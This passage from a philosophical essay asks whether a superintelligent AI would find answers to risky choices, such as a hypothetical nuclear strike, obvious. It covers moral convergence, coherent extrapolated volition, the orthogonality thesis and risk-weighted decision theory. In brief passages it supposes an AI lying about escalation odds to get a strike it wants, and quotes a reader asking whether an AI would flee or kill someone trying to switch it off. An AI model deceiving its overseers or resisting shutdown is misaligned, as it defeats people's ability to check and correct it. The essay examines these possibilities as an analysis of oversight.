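Sobel also doubts the historical evidence. Much past agreement came from arguments that contained factual and logical errors, or that were aimed at people in a poor position to object. Many of the people who came to agree already shared a moral vocabulary and an education. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. He would also need agreement among all possible rational agents, not just living humans, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters", as Sobel puts it. A single fully rational holdout would break the unanimity Smith requires. *The Intellectually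 Modest Criminal* argues that Smith never adequately answered one possible holdout, the successful criminal in Gilbert Harman's example.

Smith has since given up his original defence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon". Each carefully studies the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon believes in duties that utilitarians deny. We would have to know who is right about what is desirable to say which of them reasons ideally, but the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable. In 1994 Smith blamed lasting disagreement on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he could not define either without assuming the answer.

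Smith (2025) still argues for convergence in *The Ethics of Agency*. He defines an agent as a being that can learn about the world and satisfy its desires in it. An ideal agent does both reliably and not by luck. But every agent depends on its earlier self and on other agents, who could deceive or obstruct it. If they merely happened not to want to, its success would be luck. Smith concludes that all ideal agents must have a basic desire for every agent to have these abilities, and another not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

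Even if this argument works, the two desires conflict in case 1. A strike that stays limited would save 100,000 people, whose abilities would otherwise end with their lives. But it would do so by killing 20,000 others, which is the worst kind of interference. Smith believes his approach also shows how to balance the two desires, but setting a limit on the chance of escalation requires an exact weight for each, and it is hard to see how the nature of agency could determine these weights.

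### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky was trying to avoid relying on agreement among all possible minds.

His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is to get the box with the diamond. The AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone, including to moral beliefs that people would drop on reflection.

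Yudkowsky described three problems an AI could face in working out what a person would come to want. "Spread" means that the AI cannot predict the answer. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the answer became "massively obvious in retrospect". At long distance, the person would find it incomprehensible.

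Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few strongly oppose them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish held by 60 per cent. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, but by the time he finished the essay he saw this as a possible later feature, not part of the initial design.

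Leaving the options open is a sensible rule when waiting does little harm. In case 1, however, waiting is the same as refraining, and 100,000 people die. The dispute over the particle accelerator is similar, because keeping the accelerator off while people decide gives the cautious side what it wants. So when wishes fail to cohere, a rule of waiting favours whoever prefers inaction.

Coherence would not prove that an answer is right either. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity would cohere around disenfranchising the other 20 per cent. He was also much less confident than he had been in 2001, and did not expect to find one answer that everyone must accept. The AI would find any chain of moral logic that could convince every open-minded person, but he thought such a chain was unlikely to exist and expected that people would have to settle the question "by making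 the decision".

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This directly challenges the claim that a sufficiently intelligent observer would find the answer obvious. Yudkowsky's wording, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in 2016, is that "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal".

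Two equally intelligent observers could plausibly find different answers obvious if they had different goals. A chess program searches for moves that lead to positions with a high score, and if a programmer reverses the scoring, the same program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Similarly, two superintelligences could agree that a strike has a 5 per cent chance of escalating, but one that cared only about winning the war might find it obvious that it should order the strike, while one that cared about everyone's survival would find it obvious that it should refuse.

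The thesis is about which minds are possible, so a carefully trained AI might well share its trainers' values. Those values would come from the training, because intelligence alone is no evidence of good values. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but pointed out that no creature is. He was a little less worried about nuclear politics if AIs played a greater role, given the effects of human error and passion so far. One of his readers wrote that perfectly rational AIs would act exactly as people do when they are rational. Another asked whether the perfectly rational response to someone trying to switch you off is to run, to kill them or to let them do it, and the answer depends on what the AI wants.

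Moral realists reply that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, just as some claims in chemistry are. If there is a true answer about how much risk is acceptable, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding it.

The answer might be obvious to such an observer, but an AI can know a moral truth and not act on it. Internalist philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. Externalists deny this, and Yudkowsky includes the denial in his statement of the thesis. Smith describes R. M. Hare's "amoralist", who vividly imagines what an act would be like for everyone it affects and still has no wish about how people in general should act. Hare thought no argument could move such a person, and that the person was not irrational.

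Internalism would not make people much safer. If it is true, an AI with no motive to avoid a wrongful strike does not really judge the strike to be wrong, but it could still predict perfectly which acts people call wrong, and still launch the strike. Smith's new argument would not make people much safer either, because an AI without the two basic desires would be a defective agent by his standard but could still be very powerful.

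Realism also leaves open how precise the moral facts are. It may be a fact that a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war is too great a risk to take to end this war sooner, without there being any fact about whether the limit should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

### Values without a common scale

This kind of imprecision would not be surprising if some values cannot be traded off at an exact rate. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would cost about $140 per person per year and would take away most of people's privacy in return for a lower chance of devastation. Suppose that someone who knows all the facts judges neither the Panopticon nor the present system to be better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better, so a Panopticon that cost $139 would be better than the present system. Few people would think that a dollar settles the matter. The two options are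 then neither equal nor ranked, so even a more intelligent observer would have no ranking to find.

The dollar fails to settle the matter even for people who feel no uncertainty about either option, which suggests that at least some of the imprecision is in the values themselves. In many cases, though, someone who believes in a common scale may be right that we are simply unsure of our own values, and that a superintelligence could measure them more finely.

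Pluralism of this kind does not make every choice hard. A person may not know exactly how much privacy to give up for a given gain in safety, but can still see that saving a city justifies reading one suspect's messages and that preventing one burglary does not justify filming every bedroom.

### The rival leader

Even a superintelligence may be unable to know some facts. The most important fact in case 1 is how the enemy leader will respond to a strike, and the leader may not have decided yet. The decision may depend on the leader's guess about the AI's next move, or the leader may leave the response to chance in order to frighten the other side.

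Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that nobody can simulate a person perfectly, however much computing power they have, because quantum events make the simulation and the person diverge. He thought whole populations would be easier to predict. An AI might predict with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree to some proposal, but have no such confidence about any one person, such as an enemy leader.

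A decision can be obvious even when the outcome is unpredictable. A bet that pays 100 to 1 on rolling a six is clearly good, even though nobody can predict the roll of a fair die. Similarly, a superintelligence that could not foresee the leader's choice could still assign it a probability, and the decision would be easy for people if that probability were far from the break-even point.

### A test for obviousness

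These arguments suggest that an answer is obvious when it stays the same under every defensible combination of probabilities and values. To test an answer, we list the probabilities and values that informed and careful people could hold, work out the best option under each combination, and see whether it ever changes.

The table applies the test to case 1, counting every life equally. It gives the expected deaths from striking at several probabilities of escalation, using each of the three published death tolls. Refraining causes 100,000 deaths in every scenario.

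| Chance of escalation | 34.1 million die in a wider war | 90 million die | 287 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,724,000 | 4,519,000 | 14,369,000 |
| 1% | 361,000 | 920,000 | 2,890,000 |
| 0.1% | 54,000 | 110,000 | 307,000 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 29,000 | 49,000 |

If the chance of a wider war is 5 per cent, refraining is the better choice under all three death tolls, and it remains so if the true chance is only 1 per cent. People with different values would also refuse to strike. A person who rejects any killing of civilians would refuse, and so would one who gives full weight to future generations. A nationalist who gives foreign lives no weight would refuse too if half the victims of a wider war would be compatriots, because even the lowest toll would then mean a 5 per cent chance of losing 17 million compatriots, or about 850,000 expected deaths.

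A leader might still want to strike to avoid defeat. If a limited strike would certainly bring victory and a wider war would be as bad as defeat, the leader would have to value victory at about 1.7 million lives under the lowest toll, or 4.7 million under the middle one. Most leaders who reasoned this way would be outraged if the enemy did the same, which is a good sign that they are favouring themselves. Hare's "fanatic" would not be outraged, because he applies his ideal to everyone, including himself. The answer at 5 per cent passes the test unless we count the fanatic's values as defensible.

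The answer is not obvious near the break-even point. At a 0.1 per cent risk of a wider war, the strike has the lower expected toll if that war would kill 34.1 million people, but the higher one if it would kill 90 million. Small disagreements about whose lives count or how much weight catastrophe deserves would also change the answer. A superintelligence could narrow the range of estimated death tolls, but the disagreement about values would remain.

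More surprisingly, the strike still fails the test in the bottom row, at 0.01 per cent, even though it has the lower expected toll in every column. People who reject killing civilians, or who fear even a tiny chance of extinction, would refuse it. So in case 1, an obvious reason to refrain is much easier to find than an obvious reason to strike.

The test's weak point is the word "defensible". Whoever decides which views are defensible can make any answer obvious by excluding the people who disagree, and Smith's first argument failed because of the same circularity. Setting the ranges before anyone does the calculation, and including figures from people who are likely to oppose the result, would partly remedy this. But if the ranges are too wide, no answer will ever pass, so it helps to report how far a probability or a value would have to move before the answer changed.

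### When only the AI can see it

An answer might be obvious to a superintelligence and still look wrong to the people who have to live with it. Yudkowsky's example is an American of 1800 who sees the America of 2000. He thought that even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. People today probably hold some beliefs that will look as bad in 200 years. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not steer it. He worried that the judge might reject a good future out of shock.

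Yudkowsky favoured a strict rule between humans that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too ready to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. He did not think the same precautions suit an AI. He guessed that an AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes would do harm by arguing with people or showing them its reasoning, since they should work out their own philosophies. But people who never see the AI's reasoning cannot tell whether its answer is beyond their understanding or wrong.

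They could accept the AI's figure. Aumann's theorem gives them good reason to move towards it if the AI is honest and rational and started from the same prior as they did. However, an AI that wanted the strike for its own reasons would announce the same figure, and the orthogonality thesis implies that its intelligence doesn't rule out such motives.

Suppose the AI puts the chance of escalation at 1 in 10,000 and recommends the strike, but the real chance is 5 per cent if the AI is lying or mistaken. To minimise expected deaths, people should follow the advice only if they are at least 98.4 per cent sure that the AI's figure is correct. That standard is hard to meet for a claim they cannot check, and even being right might not give the AI any authority over them.

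Following the AI's advice without checking it is much safer when the advice is to hold back than when it is to strike. If people hold back on its advice when the chance of escalation is really 1 in 10,000, their mistake leads to about 71,000 deaths. If they strike on its advice when the chance is really 5 per cent, the expected number of deaths is about 4.4 million, or 62 times as many.

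## Why equally well-informed deciders can accept different risks

Suppose the people in case 1 could check the AI's figure for the chance of escalation, all accepted it, and agreed on how bad each outcome would be. They could still disagree about the strike, because some might give the worst outcome a weight greater than its probability. Philosophers dispute whether this is legitimate caution or a mistake. If it is a mistake, minds without faults would not make it, and the obviousness claim becomes more plausible.

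### Caution as diminishing value

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a rational decider picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the decider values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A government that minimises expected deaths is applying a special case of the theory, in which every death lowers utility by the same amount.

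The theory represents caution through the utilities a person assigns to outcomes. Take someone whose utility is the square root of the dollars they receive, so that each further dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Winning $10,000 has a utility of 100, so a coin toss for $10,000 or nothing has an expected utility of 50. A certain $2,500 also has a utility of 50, so this person would prefer any certain amount above $2,500 to the coin toss, even though the toss pays $5,000 on average.

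A government can be cautious about deaths in a similar way. It might regard the loss of 90 million people as twice as bad as 90 million separate deaths, because the country's institutions and culture would be lost too. The break-even probability in case 1 then falls from 1 in 1,125 to 1 in 2,250. But this government disagrees with one that counts each death equally about how bad the catastrophe is, so the example does not yet show that people can agree on the value of every outcome and still choose differently.

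Some caution seems unrelated to how much people value the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but does not want to risk having none. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first.

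A theorem that Matthew Rabin published in 2000 makes it harder to explain caution about risk by the diminishing value of extra money alone. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110, however rich they were. If diminishing value is their only reason, they must also refuse a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win any sum, even a billion dollars. The first refusal implies that a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value with every $210 of extra wealth. That decline compounds so quickly that a billion dollars is worth hardly more to them than a few thousand. Yet plenty of sensible people would refuse the small bet and gladly accept the large one.

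### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that create a sharper problem. The first is between lotteries A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| C | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| D | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. In the first choice, they will probably get nothing either way, so they choose the larger prize. In the second, D guarantees a fortune, and they don't want to risk losing it.

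No set of utilities fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring D to C means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, while preferring A to B means that it is smaller.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: give up expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Redescribing them might mean saying that winning nothing in C is worse than winning nothing in A, because it comes with regret at having passed up a guaranteed million. But a defender who can add a new feeling to any outcome can make almost any set of choices fit the theory.

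Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, points out that what people choose may have no bearing on what is rational. Buchak replies in *Replies to Commentators* (2017) that many people stand by the Allais choices on reflection. In two experiments from 1968, about 40 per cent of subjects made these choices. The experimenter also showed subjects an argument for each pattern of choices and asked which was more logical. In the first experiment, 80 per cent picked the argument for the Allais choices, but only 50 per cent did in the second, which described the options less numerically. Because the subjects' judgements shifted this much with the wording, they are weak evidence about rationality.

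The motive matters too. The philosopher James Joyce thinks people may choose D because they treat the certain million as already theirs and then exaggerate the pain of losing it. Both he and Buchak consider this irrational. In a 2003 study that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices, but only seven explained both decisions. Of those seven, two gave the kind of reason Buchak defends, two gave the kind Joyce suspects, and three gave a mix.

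### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities, a risk function *r*. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which the decider is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds each possible improvement on it. Expected utility theory multiplies each improvement by the chance of getting it. Buchak multiplies it by *r* of that chance. With outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ in order from worst to best, and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

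*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

The function *r* must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value, and the decider is risk-averse. A decider with this function values a gamble as if it were played twice and only the worse result counted.

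This function fits the Allais choices. If the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, as in Thoma and Weisberg's discussion of Buchak's model, A scores higher than B (0.02 against about 0.012) and D scores higher than C (1 against about 0.99).

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), the risk function describes how a person pursues their aims, rather than the aims themselves. A person choosing between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job may know exactly how much they would value each possible career. They still have to decide how far a good chance of something better makes up for a smaller chance of something worse. Buchak argues that nobody can avoid this decision, and that maximizing expected utility is one way of making it.

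### The same facts, opposite advice

In case 1, imagine that two advisers agree that the chance of escalation is 1 in 2,000 and that every death is equally bad. Refraining leads to 100,000 deaths for certain, so both advisers count it as 100,000. The first adviser uses expected utility and gets an expected toll for the strike of

20,000 × 0.9995 + 90,000,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 65,000,

and therefore recommends it. The second uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². The worst outcome is 90 million deaths, and there is a 0.9995 chance of improving on it by 89,980,000 lives. Squaring 0.9995 gives about 0.999, so the weighted toll is

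90,000,000 − 0.9995² × 89,980,000 ≈ 110,000,

and the second adviser recommends refraining.

The first adviser's break-even probability is 1 in 1,125 and the second's is about 1 in 2,250. They disagree only when the chance of escalation lies between those figures. Above that range both refrain, and below it both strike. The Swift Centre's forecasts of escalation were all well above the range. If they are even roughly right for case 1, both advisers would refrain despite their different attitudes to risk.

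Other risk functions produce a much wider band. The last row of the table uses *r*(*p*) = 1 − √(1 − *p*), which gives a disaster with probability *p* a weight of √*p*.

| How the decider weighs the strike | Toll at a 1 in 2,000 chance of escalation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, every death equally bad | 65,000 | 1 in 1,125 |
| Expected utility, catastrophe counted double | 110,000 | 1 in 2,250 |
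| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 110,000 | 1 in 2,250 |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = 1 − √(1 − *p*) | 2.0 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

The decider in the last row is less cautious about an ordinary bet than the decider who squares probabilities. The first would value a coin toss between 100 units of some good and none at 29 units, while the second would value it at only 25. Yet the first would refuse a strike with a one in 100,000 chance of escalating. So we can't infer how someone will treat tiny chances of catastrophe from how they treat ordinary bets.

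The advice in the second and third rows is the same but the reasons differ, and a single decision in case 1 cannot show which reason someone has. This matters if people want an AI to copy their caution, because the two kinds of decider choose differently in other situations.

Thoma and Weisberg, as Buchak reports, point out that a million dollars is not a final outcome, since it may lead to a good life or a bad one. Once people treat each sum as a spread of possible lives, the Allais choices are hard to fit to Buchak's theory. Buchak replies that people take the question at face value, and that the choices fit the theory better under a more realistic spread, in which a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely.

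An escalated war could also have different death tolls. Suppose it has a 78 per cent chance of killing 34.1 million people and a 22 per cent chance of killing 287 million, which averages about 90 million. Someone who uses expected utility can work with the average, and someone who squares probabilities gets almost the same result as before. But for the decider in the last row, the weighted toll rises from 2.0 million to 3.4 million. Such a decider needs to know much more about the possible wars before choosing.

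### Is only expected utility rational?

Defenders of expected utility rely heavily on the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after the same chance of some third result is mixed into both. In their 1944 version of the theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this axiom with three other conditions to show that a decider who satisfies all four acts as if maximising expected utility.

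A change to case 1 shows its appeal. On the evening before a possible strike, there is an even chance that the enemy will accept a ceasefire overnight. If it does, the army will cancel any strike and 20,000 people will die whatever the government has ordered. If it refuses, the government is in case 1, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of escalation. The government's order makes a difference only if the enemy refuses, so the possible ceasefire seems irrelevant to whether the government should order a strike.

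The adviser who squares probabilities violates the axiom here. In the evening, the weighted toll is about 65,000 for ordering the strike and 80,000 for not ordering it, so this adviser recommends the order. If the enemy refuses, the weighted tolls become 110,000 and 100,000, and the adviser wants to cancel. The recommendation changes because refraining was a gamble between 20,000 and 100,000 deaths in the evening but has a certain toll by morning, and this adviser favors certainty.

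Someone who changes their mind so predictably looks easy to exploit, since they might pay a little to place the order and a little more to cancel it. They might also prefer not to hear the news in the morning, even though it is free.

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who loses out for a similar reason. She enjoys every new species equally. On one day she can see 49 for certain at one reserve, or go to another and see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has. She thinks the two are equally likely. On a second day she has a similar choice, but the risky reserve has 100 other species if the migration has started and none if it has not. If she is slightly risk-averse and considers each day separately, she chooses the safe reserve both times and sees 98 species. She would have seen 100 for certain if she had chosen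 the risky reserve both times.

Buchak and Pettigrew both reply that a rational person looks ahead. If Sheila knows about both days, she will compare whole plans and choose the two risky trips. If she doesn't know about the second day, she misses a sure gain through ignorance, not bad reasoning. Pettigrew adds that a person who maximises expected utility can also accept two bets that together lose money for certain, if new evidence changes that person's probabilities after the first bet.

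I find this reply convincing for Sheila but less so for the ceasefire.

A government that foresees its own change of mind will not take a loss twice. But unless it can make the evening's order irrevocable, it has to settle for a plan it rates at 80,000 when a better one, rated at 65,000, was available. This gives a cautious government a strange reason to make a nuclear strike impossible to recall, although settling for the worse plan is not a sure loss.

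The other traditional argument for maximising expected utility is that it does best in the long run. Over many independent gambles, the average result tends towards the expected value, so anyone who keeps refusing favourable gambles will almost certainly end up worse off. Buchak's theory can accommodate this. If Sheila squares probabilities and plans 1,000 independent trips together, she will choose the risky reserve every time, because the good and bad trips nearly balance out. A government that regulates thousands of small, separate hazards is in a similar position.

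By contrast, if each nuclear strike has a 1 in 2,000 chance of escalating, a government would have to launch about 1,400 strikes before it had an even chance of seeing one escalate. No government will launch that many, so the long-run argument is weak in case 1.

The objection from the independence axiom is harder to answer. The axiom's defenders think that outcomes two options share cannot matter to the choice between them. Buchak thinks they can, because they help determine whether an option guarantees anything, and a guarantee is a property of the whole option. If the defenders are right, the last two rows of the table describe mistakes, and deciders who make no mistakes have one less source of disagreement. That would strengthen the obviousness claim, but the second row would still stand, so these deciders could still disagree over the same range of risks, from 1 in 2,250 to 1 in 1,125.

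### Pettigrew's extinction argument

Risk aversion can also lead to alarming conclusions. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. He imagines a donor who can give to a fund that lowers the risk of extinction, give to a fund that works for a peaceful end to humanity, or do nothing.

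His model has four possible futures. A long happy future, with 10 billion people alive at any time for a billion years, has a chance of 1 in 100,000 and a value of 10¹⁹. A long miserable future has a chance of 1 in 10 million and a value of −10¹⁹. Extinction within a century has a chance of 1 in 100, and a middling future has the remaining probability. Preventing extinction raises the probabilities of the other three futures by the same factor.

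Under expected utility, the happy future matters most because it is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. The donor should therefore try to prevent extinction, and reducing its probability by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life.

If the donor instead uses *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, which is milder than squaring, the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, so the donor should pay to hasten extinction. This level of caution is not extreme. Sheila would have it if she were indifferent between 35 species for certain and a coin toss between 100 and none.

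Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, but is more sensitive to other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, a donor with this risk function would go back to preventing extinction. The donor would do the same if the miserable future were a tenth as likely as Pettigrew assumes.

He takes no position on what to conclude. Many readers will reject the assumption that the value of a future is its total happiness minus its total suffering, or that people should always aim at the best outcome. In his earlier draft, he notes that someone could instead take the result to refute Buchak's theory.

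The argument also has a gap even for those who accept all of this. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that the donor could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, however risk-averse the donor is. They also doubt that extinction could come about peacefully, and think that attempts to hasten it could make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's donor, like the government in case 1 that overlooked a conventional attack, is choosing from too short a list of options.

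### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Expected value has the opposite problem. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. If the donor goes by expected value, they should fund the research however small that chance is.

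Fanaticism, in Wilkinson's sense, is the view that for any tiny probability and any modest benefit, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the benefit for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, extends the view to disasters, so that for any certain harm, a tiny chance of a large enough disaster is worse.

This could determine the decision in case 1. If the 80,000 people whom a limited strike saves would each live another 50 years, the strike gains 4 million years of life. Extinction would eliminate 10¹⁹ years, using Pettigrew's figure for the length and population of a long future. If the strike raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 2.5 trillion, that would cancel the gain. But someone could just as easily speculate that losing the war would raise the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion, which would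 make the strike the better choice. The decision would depend on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate, and the 100,000 deaths would hardly matter.

Risk aversion does not solve the problem. Modeling it by squaring probabilities makes a tiny chance of a wonderful outcome almost worthless, but doubles the weight of a tiny chance of disaster.

Some philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities. In case 2, this could be a serious mistake, because a society that ignored each holder's tiny chance of a detonation would overlook the large total risk. It would have to add up the risks before deciding which were small enough to ignore, but it is not clear which risks should be added together.

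Another proposal is to cap utility, so that beyond some point additional lives add almost nothing to it. The cap keeps vast outcomes from dominating the decision, but a decider near the cap would give up enormous benefits to avoid a slight increase in risk.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a decider can save 1,000 lives for certain, but exchanges this for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. Each further exchange multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by 1,000. Each one looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a trillion.

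Beckstead and Thomas consider a series of steps, each of which slightly lowers the chance of winning in return for a much larger prize. They call a theory reckless if it approves every step and the final result, and timid if it rejects some step however large the prize. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than a modest good for certain, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One alternative is that the ranking of two options could depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

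### What thinking harder could settle

A superintelligence could narrow the estimates of escalation until they fell outside the range in which the two advisers disagree. It could also find options that people had missed and show them what their caution implies. Someone who learned that they would order a strike in the evening and cancel it in the morning might change their risk function. Someone else might keep it, just as many of the subjects kept their Allais choices.

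A superintelligence might even find a decisive argument for or against the independence axiom. But if the axiom fails, no fact about the war determines the right risk function, and a governing AI would still need one. Even an AI that maximises expected utility has a risk function, *r*(*p*) = *p*, which is also a way of weighing the worst outcome against the rest.

Beckstead and Thomas's proof would also apply to a superintelligence. Any decider that ranks all such gambles must be reckless, timid or inconsistent in its rankings, and greater intelligence would only help it see the consequences of each fault more clearly when choosing among them.

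## Whose risk tolerance should count when others bear the danger

Anyone who sets a limit on risk for a whole society, whether a cabinet or a governing AI, sets it mostly for people who did not choose the danger. A mountaineer who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death risks their own life, whereas the government in case 1 risks up to 90 million lives, many of them in enemy or neutral countries whose people cannot vote in its elections. Refraining also harms people who did not choose the danger, because 100,000 die if the fighting continues.

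### Consent and compensation

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be put in danger by other people, though stronger considerations can override it. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive, since driving always carries a small chance of killing a stranger. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is also a violation. One answer is to set a probability below which the right no longer applies. Nozick objected that people who believe in rights forbid stealing even a penny, so their theory gives them no basis for choosing a threshold.

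People can waive a right by consenting. But if imposing any danger required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, each person would have a veto. One resident could stop a neighbor from driving, and the neighbor could stop the resident from heating a house with coal. Hansson expects the result to be "a society of stalemates". In case 1, the inhabitants of the cities could veto the strike and the soldiers at the front could veto refraining from it, but the government has to do one or the other.

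Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that people who handle risk by different rules would not agree to the same dangers, and nobody has shown otherwise. If they all use the same rule, their agreement comes from that rule, and hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Compensation looks more practical, at least for small risks. A factory can pay its neighbours for a small risk to their health, and those who take the money have given a kind of consent. But after a nuclear war, most of the people owed money would be dead, and the government that owed it might not exist. A government could pay in advance, but a poor family will usually accept less than a rich one for the same danger, so a government looking for the cheapest consent would put its weapons near poor people.

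### Fair shares of risk and benefit

Hansson's own answer begins with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion immediately afterwards. Or the manager can release the gas outside, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he does not. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to load nearly all the danger onto one person. Even people who share that intuition may find nine extra expected deaths hard to accept.

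A total also doesn't show who gains. The money a polluting factory brings Sweden may outweigh the damage to health, even though the people next door suffer all the damage and see little of the money. Hansson therefore looks at the balance of risk and benefit for each person. He can't require every danger to benefit the person exposed to it, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive across town. But people can exchange dangers. Someone may live beside a factory whose product they never use, and use a product whose factory endangers somebody else.

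Such an exchange can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class leads a protected life while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that people may expose someone to a danger only if that person gains from the wider system of risks and benefits and gets a fair share of what it produces.

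This criterion affects nuclear policy. The members of an alliance share both the danger and the protection of its arsenal, but a neutral neighbour downwind gets only the danger. A government that plans a strike owes that neighbour some benefit in return, and lives saved elsewhere do not count as one, however many there are. In case 2, citizens who do not want a weapon live among 10,000 people who hold one, so an equal right to own one gives them little in exchange for the danger.

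Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and it has a large gap because no one can apply its criterion without first choosing an attitude to risk. Whether an arsenal works to someone's advantage depends on how much weight they give to the worst outcome, so a cautious citizen and a bold one with identical prospects can reach opposite conclusions.

### Limits on each person's risk

Despite Nozick's objection, people set thresholds in practice. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are difficult to find. He is describing the levels people accept, which may not be the levels they ought to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as a process in which an organisation sets its criteria before it analyses the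 risk. That order makes it harder to choose a limit to suit a conclusion.

Checking whether a danger meets such a low limit is difficult. Epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10 per cent or more above the normal rate. Since roughly one person in ten dies of a disease as common as coronary disease, a pollutant could kill one more person in every 100, a thousand times the limit of 1 in 100,000, without anyone being able to measure it. Regulators therefore have to rely on theory and safety factors where they cannot measure the risk. Nuclear escalation is even harder to check because it has no normal rate for comparison.

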